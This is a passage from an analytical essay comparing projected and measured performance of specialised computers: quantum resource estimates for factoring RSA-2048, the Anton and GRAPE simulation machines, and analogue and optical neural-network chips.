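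Even d = 27 is barely enough. A simplified version of their machine has about 14,000 patches and runs for 25 billion rounds, which gives a 27% chance that an error ruins the run. Raising d to 29 would cut this risk about tenfold but would take 15% more qubits. They kept d at 27 and allowed for retries.

About a quarter of the patches hold no data. The surface code can't directly perform the Toffoli gate, the main operation in addition, so the machine has to prepare "magic states" for it in separate areas called factories. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) includes a deliberately oversimplified calculation that multiplies 4,096 logical qubits by 729 physical qubits each to get 3 million. It uses the same code distance as Gidney and Ekerå but leaves out the factories, the checking qubits and the space for moving data. Gidney and Ekerå include these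 and estimate 20 million.

### What the hardware has to do

Besides the error rate, an estimate depends on three properties of the hardware. The cycle time is the length of one round of checks, and Gidney and Ekerå assume 1 microsecond. The reaction time is how long the control electronics take to interpret a measurement and choose the next operation, and they assume 10 microseconds. They also assume that each qubit connects only to its nearest neighbours on a flat grid, which suits superconducting circuits.

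The surface code works only if the error rate is below a threshold of about 1%, and it becomes very expensive close to that threshold. Gidney and Ekerå give a rule of thumb for V, the number of qubits multiplied by the running time, at an error rate of p:

V(p) ≈ V(0.1%) / (−log₁₀ p − 2)³.

Compared with its value at an error rate of 0.1%, V is an eighth as large at 0.01%, nearly three times as large at 0.2%, and seven times as large at 0.3%.

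### From 6.5 billion qubits to 20 million

Gidney and Ekerå also collected earlier estimates for 2,048-bit numbers. The totals below use qubit-days as a substitute for dollar-days, so they are not prices. The last column roughly corrects for different cycle times by assuming that halving the cycle time halves the total.

| Estimate | Error rate | Cycle time (microseconds) | Qubits | Days | Million qubit-days | Same, at 1 microsecond |
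|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Meter and colleagues, 2009 | 0.2% | 49 | 6.5 billion | 410 | 2,600,000 | 53,000 |
| Jones and colleagues, 2010 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 620 million | 10 | 6,200 | 25,000 |
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 billion | 1.1 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| O'Gorman and Campbell, 2017 | 0.1% | 10 | 230 million | 3.7 | 850 | 85 |
| Gheorghiu and Mosca, 2019 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 170 million | 1 | 170 | 850 |
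| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 0.1% | 1 | 20 million | 0.31 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The largest drop in the table, between 2009 and 2010, came from assuming better hardware. The total fell by a factor of 420. The assumed cycle became 196 times faster, and halving the error rate accounts for a further factor of nearly 3 by the rule of thumb. Together, these two changes more than explain the drop.

The total fell between 2010 and 2012 because the design improved, even though Fowler and colleagues assumed a slower cycle. They used a simpler circuit for addition and 1,200 magic state factories instead of 7,000. O'Gorman and Campbell's corrected total is lower still, but they assumed that any qubit could interact with any other, which a flat grid of superconducting circuits doesn't allow.

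Fowler and colleagues' assumptions are close to those of Gidney and Ekerå, whose total is about 190 times lower. Most of that gain came from cutting the number of Toffoli gates from 340 billion to 2.7 billion, with three changes to the arithmetic:

- A way of storing remainders, due to Christof Zalka, lets the machine use ordinary addition instead of a slower kind that has to wrap around at the number being factored. This saves a factor of 2.5.
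- The machine handles several bits at once by looking up results that an ordinary computer has worked out in advance. This saves a factor of about 40.
- Ekerå and Johan Håstad had shown how to compute the sum of the two prime factors instead of the repeat length. The sum and the product determine the factors: two numbers that add up to 18 and multiply to 77 must be 7 and 11. This takes a quarter fewer multiplications.

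They also split each long addition into pieces that run in parallel, which shortens the computation without reducing the number of gates. That leaves a factor of about 1.5 to be explained by better factories and a better layout.

None of these changes requires better qubits. MIT Technology Review's *How a quantum computer could break 2048-bit RSA encryption in 8 hours* reported that code-breaking machines were "significantly closer to reality than anyone suspected", although only the design had improved.

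### A quarter less work, or 18 times fewer qubits

Gidney (2025), *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, estimates a running time of less than a week. It keeps the hardware assumptions of the 2019 estimate, which required 20 million qubits for 8 hours. On the rounded figures, the new estimate saves no qubit-hours, since a million qubits for a week is 168 million qubit-hours and the 2019 estimate comes to 160 million.

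By the exact figures, the 2025 machine needs 107 million qubit-hours, about a quarter less than the 142 million for the 2019 machine. It has 22 times fewer qubits but takes 16 times as long. A run of the 2019 machine takes 5.1 hours and has up to a 31% chance of failing, so the expected time is 7.4 hours. The 2025 machine has 897,864 qubits and needs about 9.2 successful runs of 12.07 hours each, which takes 4.96 days once failures are included.

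Running the 2019 design more slowly would not have made it as small as Gidney's 2025 design. Gidney and Ekerå also described a version of the 2019 design with one factory instead of 28. It needed 16 million qubits and took 6 days, so it was 19 times slower but only 20% smaller. It couldn't shrink much further, because its roughly 6,200 logical qubits would take up nearly 10 million physical ones even without a factory. For a running time of 5 or 6 days, the 2025 design needs 18 times fewer qubits than the one-factory version.

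That is a large gain for someone struggling to build a big enough machine. It matters much less to an attacker who already has one and wants to break many keys, because machine time per key fell by only a quarter.

Most of the reduction in size came from using fewer logical qubits and storing them more densely. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to replace arithmetic on one huge number with separate calculations for thousands of small primes. The machine keeps only the leading digits of the combined result, so it never stores a full 2,048-bit value. Their method needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney reduced this to 6.5 billion, which is still more than twice the 2019 figure. His version needs only about 1,400 logical qubits at its peak.

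Most of those logical qubits are idle at any moment. Gidney stores the idle ones in a denser code that takes 430 physical qubits each, compared with 1,352 for an active one. The machine also has six magic state factories, and a newer way of preparing the states shrinks each factory to a tenth of its former area.

Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again without changing the assumptions about the hardware.

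### Smaller machines on different hardware

The lower estimates of 2026 do change those assumptions. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), Iceberg Quantum's Pinnacle design needs fewer than 100,000 qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper from Google, notes that Pinnacle would run for nearly a month and that each qubit would need ten connections, which a flat grid can't provide. Its error-correcting codes also lack extensive simulations and efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred. Just under 100,000 qubits running for 30 days would total about 3 million qubit-days, a third less than Gidney's estimate. Most of the reduction in qubits therefore comes from accepting a longer run and hardware that is harder to build.

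*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) considers a machine that uses atoms as qubits and can rearrange them during the calculation. It estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 67,000 or 102,000 qubits, depending on how many operations run in parallel.

Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the French company Alice & Bob, project the smallest machine. They estimate that 22,593 of the company's "cat qubits" could factor a 2,048-bit number in 3.14 days. A cat qubit stores its state in an electromagnetic field inside a superconducting circuit. Like other qubits, it can suffer bit flips and phase flips. Adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit flips are rare enough to ignore, the machine has to correct only phase flips,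 which takes far fewer qubits.

The calculation is almost the same as Gidney's. It uses 1,433 logical qubits and about 7.3 billion Toffoli gates, slightly more of each than his. The 40-fold reduction in physical qubits therefore comes from the assumed hardware and the codes designed for it. Including factories, the cat machine has about 16 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with about 640 in Gidney's.

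| Version of the cat-qubit machine | Qubits | Time | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, no bit flips | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 71,000 |
| Phase flips twice as common | 25,673 | 3.63 days | 93,000 |
| Simpler error-correcting code | 49,649 | 2.67 days | 133,000 |
| A bit flip about once an hour per qubit | about 45,000 | at least 3.14 days | at least 141,000 |
| Faster version | 610,530 | 1.25 hours | 32,000 |

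Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) reports that the faster version spreads its qubits over ten machines. It also notes that the work has not been peer reviewed and that Alice & Bob has an obvious interest in the result. The least favourable version in the table still needs only about a thirtieth as many qubit-days as Gidney's machine.

Pappalardo and colleagues write that progress since 2010 has cut the total by five orders of magnitude, to 70,000 qubit-days. That reduction combines better designs with better assumed hardware. Gidney assumes the same error rate and cycle time as Fowler and colleagues, and reaches a total about 250 times smaller. Trend lines through published qubit counts, such as the one in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation*, also mix design improvements with changes in assumed hardware. Google's paper avoids this by comparing only estimates with similar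 hardware, and warns that a small machine with demanding specifications may be harder to make than a larger, simpler one.

### The hardware that exists

In 2025, Jacobs's *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* gave IBM's 1,121-qubit Condor as an example of the machines then available. Gidney's design needs 800 times as many qubits. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, the largest array in late 2026 was at the California Institute of Technology and had 6,100 atoms held by lasers, but it wasn't a working computer. The smaller of the two atom-based estimates calls for 11 times as many atoms.

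Error correction is further behind than these counts suggest. In a 2024 experiment on its Willow chip, Google stored one logical qubit in 101 physical ones, at a code distance of 7. The logical qubit failed about once in 700 rounds, and each increase of 2 in the distance cut the failure rate by a factor of 2.14. Gidney and Ekerå assume a factor of 10. With a factor of 2.14, a failure rate of one in 10^15 would require a distance of about 81 and 13,400 physical qubits per logical one, ten times Gidney's figure for an active qubit. A lower physical error rate would reduce this number quickly.

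Willow's cycle time was 1.1 microseconds, close to the assumed value. Its decoder took 63 microseconds on average to respond, even on a smaller patch, while the assumed reaction time was 10 microseconds.

These differences seldom appear in the estimates. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) argues that no published estimate carries the range of measured error rates through to its final qubit count. Readers see a single figure and can't tell how much of it depends on hardware that nobody has demonstrated.

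The gap between assumed and measured performance is especially clear for cat qubits. A design that ignores bit flips needs each qubit to go about 100 years between them, and even then the flips would make the run about 11% longer. UA.News reports a measured time between flips of 44 minutes, about 1.2 million times shorter. The version that tolerates a bit flip about once an hour is much closer to what the company has measured and needs only twice as many qubits, so the 100-year assumption matters less than it first appears. Building tens of thousands of such qubits and running them together is a separate problem.

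Jacobs reports that IBM aims to build a 100,000-qubit machine by 2033. That would be a ninth of the size Gidney estimates is needed, but large enough for Pinnacle if each qubit had the required connections.

### What people have checked so far

The mathematics is the most thoroughly checked part of these estimates. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets out the algorithm for 2,048-bit keys in a form that proof-checking software can verify, but it leaves out noise and therefore error correction.

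Gidney wrote his algorithm as a program and tested it in a simulator. The simulator follows only a few randomly chosen cases, so it can check the arithmetic but not the interference between cases, on which the quantum speed-up depends. He also ran part of the preparation, which is done on an ordinary computer, for the 2,048-bit number from RSA's factoring challenge. A 128-core machine took ten seconds to find a suitable set of 25,000 primes. It is still a conjecture that such sets can always be found efficiently.

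The physical layout has had less testing. Gidney worked out detailed mock-ups of the main operations but left simulations of the dense storage under load to future work. He worried that the storage might perform slightly worse while sending data to the rest of the machine. Rounding his estimate up to a million qubits left about 100,000 spare to cover this.

No one has run the whole calculation with error correction at any useful size. The experiments mentioned by MIT Technology Review, which factored 143 in 2012 and 56,153 in 2014, are very weak evidence about a large machine. Pappalardo and colleagues note that some parts of the algorithm become irrelevant even for a 128-bit number, so factoring one wouldn't test those parts.

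They propose a better intermediate test, a 512-bit version of the problem behind Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Ordinary computers can already solve it, but a quantum computer would need every component required to factor a 2,048-bit RSA key. They estimate it would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Each qubit would have to go about two months between bit flips, roughly 2,000 times longer than the measured 44 minutes.

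## Anton and GRAPE, simulation machines that were projected and then built

D. E. Shaw Research, a company in New York, built Anton to simulate proteins. Astrophysicists at the University of Tokyo built the GRAPE series (short for "gravity pipe") to simulate stars. Both teams published the speeds they expected and later the speeds they achieved, so their projections can be checked directly.

### Molecular dynamics on 512 chips

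A molecular dynamics program simulates the motion of every atom in a molecule and the water around it. It calculates the force on each atom, moves the atom slightly, and repeats from the new positions. If each step covers 2.5 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), simulating one millisecond takes 400 billion steps. Many important changes in proteins happen on that timescale, but by 2007 only a few simulations had reached even a microsecond.

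A step can't begin until the previous one has finished, so extra computers can only divide the work within a step. Eventually they lose more time exchanging data than they save. Shaw, Deneroff and colleagues, in *Anton, a Special-Purpose Machine for Molecular Dynamics Simulation*, found that NAMD, a standard molecular dynamics program, ran more slowly on 512 processor cores than on 256. To simulate a millisecond in two months, a machine has to finish each step in about 13 microseconds.

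Anton simulates a molecule's motion with 512 identical ASICs. It divides the space around the molecule into 512 boxes, eight in each direction, and each chip handles the atoms in one box. The chips send each other thousands of messages per step. This communication makes Anton more like the large factoring designs than the DES machines, whose chips worked independently.

An ordinary processor spends about 60% of the simulation time on forces between nearby atoms and another 30% on electrical forces over longer distances, which the program calculates by spreading the atoms' charges over a mesh and applying a Fourier transform. By Amdahl's law, a chip that sped up only this 90% could never make the simulation more than 10 times faster, so the designers accelerated the remaining tasks as well. Each chip has 32 hardwired pipelines for the forces between nearby atoms and for moving data to and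 from the mesh. Programmable processors handle the Fourier transform, the chemical bonds and the movement of the atoms. The hardwired pipelines look up the force formulas in tables that software can refill, because scientists might later want to change their models of these forces.

Shaw, Dror and colleagues, in *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, timed each task on the finished machine and on one core of an ordinary processor:

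| Task | Anton's circuits | Ordinary core | Anton | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces between nearby atoms | Fixed | 164.4 ms | 1.9 µs | 87,000 |
| Moving data to and from the mesh | Fixed | 8.8 ms | 2.0 µs | 4,400 |
| Fourier transform | Programmable | 1.4 ms | 8.9 µs | 160 |
| Chemical bonds | Programmable | 2.7 ms | 4.1 µs | 660 |
| Moving the atoms | Programmable | 3.4 ms | 1.6 µs | 2,100 |
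| Whole step | Both | 184.5 ms | 15.4 µs | 12,000 |

The table omits one small correction, and some of Anton's tasks overlap in time. The Fourier transform takes 1% of the time on the ordinary core and 58% on Anton, because the other tasks sped up much more.

The settings in the table suit Anton. The team calculated more of the electrical forces directly and used a coarser mesh, which moved work from the Fourier transform to the fixed pipelines. This cut Anton's time per step by more than half but doubled the ordinary core's time. When each machine uses the settings that suit it, the core needs 88.5 milliseconds per step, and Anton's speed-up falls from 12,000 to 5,700.

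### Projected and measured speed

In 2007, Shaw and colleagues projected that Anton would be finished by the end of 2008 and would simulate 14,500 nanoseconds of molecular motion per day. The speed was for a standard test system of 23,558 atoms, a protein called DHFR surrounded by water. They repeated both projections in 2008.

The first full machine started work in October 2008, and in 2009 Shaw and colleagues reported 16,400 nanoseconds per day on the same system. The step length, mesh and other main settings matched those in the projection. The force formulas came from a different standard set, which probably made little difference to the speed. The optimism factor for speed alone is therefore 14,500/16,400, or 0.88, so the projection was slightly pessimistic.

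The finished chips also ran faster than planned, at 485 MHz instead of 400. The projected speed implies about 5,960 clock cycles per step, and the measured speed implies about 6,390. The machine therefore did 7% less work per cycle than expected, but the higher clock rate more than made up for it. At the planned 400 MHz, the optimism factor would have been about 1.07.

The projection of Anton's lead over ordinary computers was less accurate. In 2007 Anton was projected to run 84 times as fast as Desmond, the fastest program on a cluster of ordinary computers. D. E. Shaw Research had written Desmond using techniques it discovered while designing Anton. By 2009 Desmond had reached 471 nanoseconds per day on a newer cluster, and Anton's measured lead was 35 times. Few people used clusters in the way that produced this speed, because it left most of the processor cores idle, and typical speeds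 were closer to 100 nanoseconds per day.

Shaw and colleagues wrote that "history is littered with the corpses of specialized machines", and they expected ordinary computers to become about ten times faster during Anton's five years of development. They went ahead because they expected Anton to be over 1,000 times faster than anything available when they started.

This success is limited evidence for the reliability of other projections. It concerns speed, so it would not reveal a cost overrun. The projection was also made only 16 months before the machine started work, when the team had already designed most of the chip. Shamir and Tromer, by contrast, published their speed estimate for TWIRL before anyone had done a detailed circuit design.

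### Simulating the chip before making it

The 2007 figure came from a simulator that modelled all 512 chips and ran at roughly ten clock cycles per second, about 40 million times slower than the real machine. Shaw and colleagues reported that its models of the network routers and programmable processors matched the detailed circuit designs cycle for cycle, and that its models of the fixed pipelines and memory system were accurate to within 10%. For a few analogue parts, such as the connections to memory chips, the hardware designers supplied estimates they expected to be within 20%. The 7% difference per cycle is within the 10% and 20% margins, but the team may have improved its software between 2007 and 2009, which could hide a larger error in the simulator.

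Such a slow simulator was still useful because every step repeats the same tasks, so a few steps are enough to estimate the speed of a run of billions. Grossman, Young and colleagues describe in *Simulation and Embedded Software Development for Anton* how the team kept even those few steps manageable. The full machine has 6,656 programmable processors. The simulator could use detailed models of the processors on one chip and faster, approximate models of those on the other 511. Programmers labelled the approximate models with the time each calculation should take, based on results from the detailed ones. They also used the simulator to write Anton's software before the chips existed.

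Correct timing would have been worthless if the answers were wrong. Anton rounds numbers differently from ordinary processors, and a tiny bias could build up over billions of steps. Grossman, Salmon and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Simulation-Based Verification of Anton, a Special-Purpose Parallel Machine*, describe how the team checked the design at four levels of detail:

- A program that reproduced Anton's arithmetic exactly, but not its timing, ran almost ten million steps in about a week. The total energy of the simulated molecules stayed nearly constant, as it should.
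- The simulator of the whole machine would have needed about 100 years for ten million steps, so the team compared the two programs over runs of tens of steps. The results matched bit for bit.
- A far more detailed model of the chip's circuits took the place of one of the 512 simulated chips. The longest of these runs covered 100 steps and took two and a half days.
- Separate software proved that the final logic gates were equivalent to the detailed circuit model.

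The first chips arrived at the start of 2008. In seven months of testing, the team found six logic bugs. Three were in circuits next to the memory and network connections, which the team had left out of the full-chip simulation and checked separately. The other three involved a rare numerical overflow that had not occurred in the hundreds of thousands of steps simulated on the detailed model. Software could work around all six, so the team kept using its first chips. Grossman and colleagues don't compare the simulator's timing with that of the finished chips, so the 7% difference is still the closest we have to a test of the simulator's accuracy.

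The method was good enough to use again. Grossman, Towles and colleagues (2013) report in *The role of cascade, a cycle-based simulation infrastructure* that the same simulation software was also used to design Anton's successor.

### One formula in hardware

Every star in a cluster pulls on every other, so a cluster of N stars involves about N² forces. GRAPE calculates these forces, and an ordinary workstation does everything else. The workstation selects the stars to move next and sends their positions to GRAPE. GRAPE adds up the pull of all the other stars on each one, and the workstation collects the totals and updates the stars' positions. A scientist can keep an existing program and replace only its innermost loop with a call to GRAPE.

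*The GRAPE-4, a Teraflops Stellar Dynamics Computer* explains that the workstation's share of the work grows in proportion to N, the number of stars, and GRAPE's in proportion to N², so with enough stars the workstation can always keep up. Hut, Arnold and colleagues (1997), in *GRAPE-6*, report that for clusters of 20,000 to 50,000 stars, a workstation doing 100 to 200 million calculations per second could keep GRAPE-4 above half its peak speed, which was more than 5,000 times the workstation's. In contrast, a single TWINKLE device would have needed nine PCs to keep it busy.

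Fukushige, Hut and Makino, three of GRAPE's designers, explain its success in *High-Performance Special-Purpose Computers in Science*. They point out that ordinary processors use most of their transistors to move data around flexibly, and that the share doing arithmetic keeps shrinking. In a GRAPE chip the path of the data never changes, so nearly all the transistors can do arithmetic. The designers advise against building a programmable computer, because a small group has little chance of beating the engineers at large companies. Those companies don't design hardware for a single formula, so a small group that does has almost no competition.

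*The Formation of Galaxies* projected that GRAPE-4 would be ready by 1995, and the Tokyo group finished it that year. Its roughly 1,700 chips had a combined peak speed of 1.08 teraflops, or trillion calculations per second, just above the 1 teraflops that earlier studies had estimated was needed to simulate even a small star cluster. According to Fukushige and colleagues, the first general-purpose computer with similar performance came two years later and cost around $50 million.

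One account puts GRAPE-4's own cost at 240 million yen, or around $2 million. *N-body Simulation of Galaxy Formation on GRAPE-4 Special-Purpose Computer* gives 150 million yen, including 70 million for design. The first figure is 1.6 times the second, the same ratio as between the two published prices of EFF's DES machine.

Real simulations on GRAPE-4 ran well below its peak speed. A simulation of two black holes in a galaxy used a sixth of the machine and reached 112 gigaflops (billion calculations per second), or 62% of that part's peak. A simulation of matter around a galaxy used three quarters of the machine and reached 332 gigaflops, or 41% of that part's peak. Peak speed therefore overstated actual speed on these simulations by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, even though the machine met its specification.

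### GRAPE-6 missed its target

The designers had more trouble with GRAPE-6, the next machine in the line. In 1997 Hut and colleagues planned a mixed system with a speed of 50 to 100 teraflops. Custom chips would calculate gravity, and FPGAs would handle whatever took most of the remaining time. In simulations that include gas, gravity takes more than 90% of the time, and the gas calculations take more than 90% of the rest. Speeding up gravity alone could therefore limit the overall speedup to as little as 10 times, while speeding up both would raise the limit to about 100. Hut and colleagues rejected an all-FPGA machine because they expected it to cost about 100 times as much for the same performance.

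The machine the group ended up building was essentially a larger GRAPE-4. In 1998 Fukushige and colleagues expected it within a year, with at least 100 times GRAPE-4's speed. *Direct Simulation of Dense Stellar Systems with GRAPE-6* later gave a completion date of 2001 and a target of more than 100 teraflops, from around 3,000 chips of 40 gigaflops each. By then a four-board system with a peak of 2.1 teraflops was running.

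*GRAPE-6*, by Makino, Fukushige and colleagues, describes the finished machine, which had 2,048 chips of 30.8 gigaflops each. Its peak speed was about 63 teraflops, 58 times GRAPE-4's. The optimism factor for peak speed is at least 1.6, or 1.9 if the plan is taken as 3,000 chips of 40 gigaflops each. Most of the shortfall came from having fewer chips, which should also have made the machine cheaper, so the factor of 1.3 from slower chips is probably the better guide to the error in performance per dollar.

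GRAPE also eventually lost its lead. *Hierarchical N-body simulations with auto-tuning for heterogeneous systems* (2011) attributes this to the rising cost of making chips, which left most research groups unable to afford a custom processor, and to GPUs, which offered the same capability for much less money.

### What these teams had

The designers of Anton and GRAPE knew exactly what their machines had to calculate. GRAPE used Newton's law of gravity, which wasn't going to change, and Anton's designers noted that the most computationally demanding part of their work was also the best established. They invented new ways to divide the calculation among chips, but they could test these against existing programs. TWIRL's designers were less sure of their inputs and had to correct the limit on small primes after their first draft.

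They also had working circuits or detailed designs to measure. The Tokyo group first built GRAPE-1 from standard parts in 1989, then put its pipeline on a custom chip for GRAPE-3. It developed GRAPE-4 from GRAPE-2 in the same way. TWIRL's designers had no working predecessor to measure. Even after running a machine with about 1,700 similar chips, the Tokyo group still overestimated the speed of its GRAPE-6 chip by 30%.

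Cost was a smaller obstacle for GRAPE than for the factoring designs. GRAPE-4, including its design, cost about a tenth of TWIRL's estimated one-time cost for 1,024-bit numbers. Anton must have been far more expensive than GRAPE-4, but the company behind it could afford to build several machines and provide one for others to use. According to PSC's *Anton*, a page from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, D. E. Shaw Research provides Anton's successor, Anton 2, free of charge for non-commercial research, and the US National Institutes of Health supports the hosting. Anton 2 replaced the original machine at the center in 2016.

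Both teams wanted to use the machines themselves. By 2009 D. E. Shaw Research had four Antons, and one had simulated a protein for 1,031 microseconds, about 100 times longer than the previous record. More than 40 smaller GRAPE-3 and GRAPE-4 systems went to astronomers at other institutes. Researchers always have more proteins and star clusters to simulate, so the design cost was worth paying even for a few machines. The academics who designed TWIRL presumably had no similar need for a machine that breaks keys.

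## Analogue and optical chips for neural networks

Anton and GRAPE had fixed circuits but still worked with digital numbers. Analogue chips represent a number by the strength of a current or the brightness of a beam of light, and use the physical behaviour of the current or light to do the arithmetic. Neural networks suit these chips because training or running one consists mostly of multiplying and adding, and small errors in the sums often do little harm.

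### Multiplying a whole matrix at once

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input numbers by a table of stored weights and adds up the products to get its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and needs a million multiplications. A digital chip has to move the weights to its arithmetic circuits. Ryan Hamerly, Liane Bernstein and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* that even highly optimised digital chips use most of their energy to move data.

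An electronic analogue chip keeps the weights in a crossbar, a grid of wires with a small resistive device at every crossing. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. The current through each device is the voltage multiplied by the device's conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The currents in a column add up in its wire. If a column has two devices with conductances of 0.5 and 0.2 microsiemens, and their rows carry 1 and 3 volts, the column delivers 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 microamps. All the columns do this at once, and the weights stay in the crossbar.

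Optical chips can do the same with light. The inputs set the brightness of the beams, adjustable components let through a fraction of each beam that depends on the weight, and a detector at each output adds up the light that arrives.

### The price of conversion

The rest of the computer is digital, so an analogue chip has to turn every input into a voltage or a beam and every output back into a number. An array with N inputs and N outputs does N² multiplications but only 2N conversions, so

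conversion energy per multiplication = (energy to convert one input and one output) / N.

A large array spreads the energy used to convert numbers between digital and analogue form over many multiplications, but a small one can use more energy on conversion than it saves on multiplication. TWINKLE, the optical factoring device, had a similar weakness, because ordinary computers had to prepare all the data it processed.

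The energy a converter uses per conversion rises roughly in proportion to the number of levels it distinguishes, which is 16 at 4 bits and 256 at 8 bits. The stored weights can also drift, because some memory materials slowly change their conductance after the chip has set it, and optical components shift with temperature. The chip needs extra circuits to correct these changes.

### A projected gain of 30,000

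In *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* (2016), the IBM researchers Gokmen and Vlasov designed an analogue chip for training neural networks. The paper is known for its projected speed-up of 30,000 times.

Each training step runs the network forwards on an example, runs it backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and then changes the weights. Engineers had known for over 50 years that a crossbar could do the multiplications. Changing all the weights at once was harder, because each change is the product of two numbers, one for the weight's row and one for its column.

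Gokmen and Vlasov proposed sending random pulses along the rows and columns, with more pulses for larger numbers. A device would change its conductance slightly only when pulses from its row and column arrived together. If a row carries a pulse 50% of the time and a column 40% of the time, the two coincide 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). The coincidences therefore multiply the two numbers, and the whole grid can update its weights in 20 nanoseconds.

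Gokmen and Vlasov's basic unit, a tile, had 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. They calculated that it would do 419 trillion operations per second on 2 watts, or 210 trillion operations per second per watt, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The converters that digitise the outputs would use half the power. Giving each column its own converter would take up 104 square millimetres, 39 times the area of the grid, so they had each group of 64 columns share one faster converter.

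A full chip also needs digital circuits to process the numbers between layers and carry them from tile to tile. Gokmen and Vlasov limited the chip to 250 watts and compared three versions with existing processors:

| System | Trillion operations per second | Watts | Trillion operations per second per watt | Speed-up over the CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-core IBM Power8 CPU | 0.676 | 250 | 0.0027 | 1 |
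| Nvidia K40 GPU | 4.3 | 242 | 0.018 | 6.4 |
| 12 tiles, CPU-style cores | 5,000 | 250 | 20 | 7,400 |
| 50 tiles, GPU-style cores | 21,000 | 250 | 84 | 31,000 |
| 100 tiles, one digital core | 420 | 22 | 19 | 620 |

The supporting circuits cut a tile's efficiency by a factor of 2.5 in the best version and by about 10 in the other two.

The 30,000-fold gain is correctly calculated, but its baseline is a CPU. GPUs were already common for training neural networks, and the projected chip would have been about 4,900 times as fast as one of them, the K40. In 2021 *Enabling Training of Neural Networks on Noisy Hardware* gave the speed of Nvidia's A100 GPU as 150 trillion operations per second, 35 times the K40's, partly because newer GPUs multiply at lower precision. The chip projected in 2016 would have been 140 times as fast as an A100, so the choice of baseline and five years of digital progress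 together account for a factor of about 220 in the original 30,000.

### A device nobody had

The remaining factor of 140 depended on a resistive device that did not exist. The device had to fit within 0.04 square microns, have an average resistance of 24 megohms, and move between its lowest and highest conductance in about 1,000 steps.

Gokmen and Vlasov derived these requirements by simulating a network with about 235,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 2.0%, and they accepted up to 0.3 percentage points more. The network tolerated random variation of 150% in the size of individual steps, but it was much more sensitive to a difference between upward and downward steps. If a device's upward steps are larger than its downward steps, equal numbers of upward and downward pulses gradually raise its weight, and the network learns incorrectly.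 The chip's control circuits could correct an imbalance shared by all the devices, but the imbalance could vary by only about 2% from one device to another. Gokmen and Vlasov wrote that existing memory technologies might not meet all the requirements at once.

Follow-up work in 2017 did not produce the device. *Training Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* (2017) repeats the 30,000-fold figure and describes tests in simulation. *Analog CMOS-based Resistive Processing Unit for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) describes finding a suitable device as critical and proposes a substitute cell built from conventional circuit components, also tested in simulation. Such a cell is easier to manufacture, but it would almost certainly be larger than 0.04 square microns, and the projected performance depended on fitting 16.8 million devices into each grid.

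### What IBM's Hermes chip achieved

IBM did build an analogue chip, Hermes, but it was designed to run trained networks, not to train them. It stores weights in phase-change material, whose resistance changes when heated. Gokmen and Vlasov noted that such devices can only raise their conductance during training, so the weights eventually get stuck. This limitation matters far less in a chip that keeps its weights fixed.

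Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), several of them at IBM, put its efficiency at 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*. Gokmen and Vlasov's figure is 8.6 times as high for their best chip and 21 times as high for their tile.

Most of the shortfall arises because the projection assumed a much larger array than those in Hermes, which has 64 cores with 256 × 256 weights each. In the 2016 tile, the converters and other circuits along the edges use 1.7 of the 2 watts. A tile with 256 rows and columns would need a sixteenth of those circuits but would do only 1/256 of the multiplications, so efficiency would fall from 210 to about 15. Hermes reaches two thirds of that, even though each pass takes 127 nanoseconds instead of the 80 that Gokmen and Vlasov allowed, so their estimates for the supporting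 circuits were not far off.

The grid's size depends on the resistance of the missing device. Long wires also have resistance, and if the devices conduct too well, the voltage drops before it reaches the far end of a row. The resistance each device needs rises with the square of the number of columns. By Gokmen and Vlasov's formula, a 256-column array would work with devices of under 100 kilohms, 1/256 of the resistance that the 4,096-column grid needs.

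A 250-watt chip with Hermes's efficiency would do about 2,400 trillion operations per second, 16 times as many as an A100. This comparison overstates the advantage, because Hermes multiplies less precisely and doesn't train networks, and GPUs have become faster since the A100.

Both designs save memory traffic only if the whole network fits on its chips. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which would fill 208 of the 50-tile chips or nearly 42,000 Hermes chips. Fewer chips would have to keep loading new weights, which would remove most of the reason for using a crossbar.

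### Less than a thousandth of the energy

Optical chips avoid the resistance of long wires, and the early projections for them were even more ambitious. *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits* (2016) describes an MIT chip with 56 interferometers. An interferometer splits light between two paths and recombines it, and a small adjustment to one path changes how much light leaves by each exit. The chip ran a network with four neurons in each layer to recognise four vowel sounds. It was right 77% of the time, according to Optics & Photonics News. Yichen Shen, one of its lead designers, told MIT News in 2017 that chips of this kind could in principle use less than a thousandth as much energy per operation as electronic chips.

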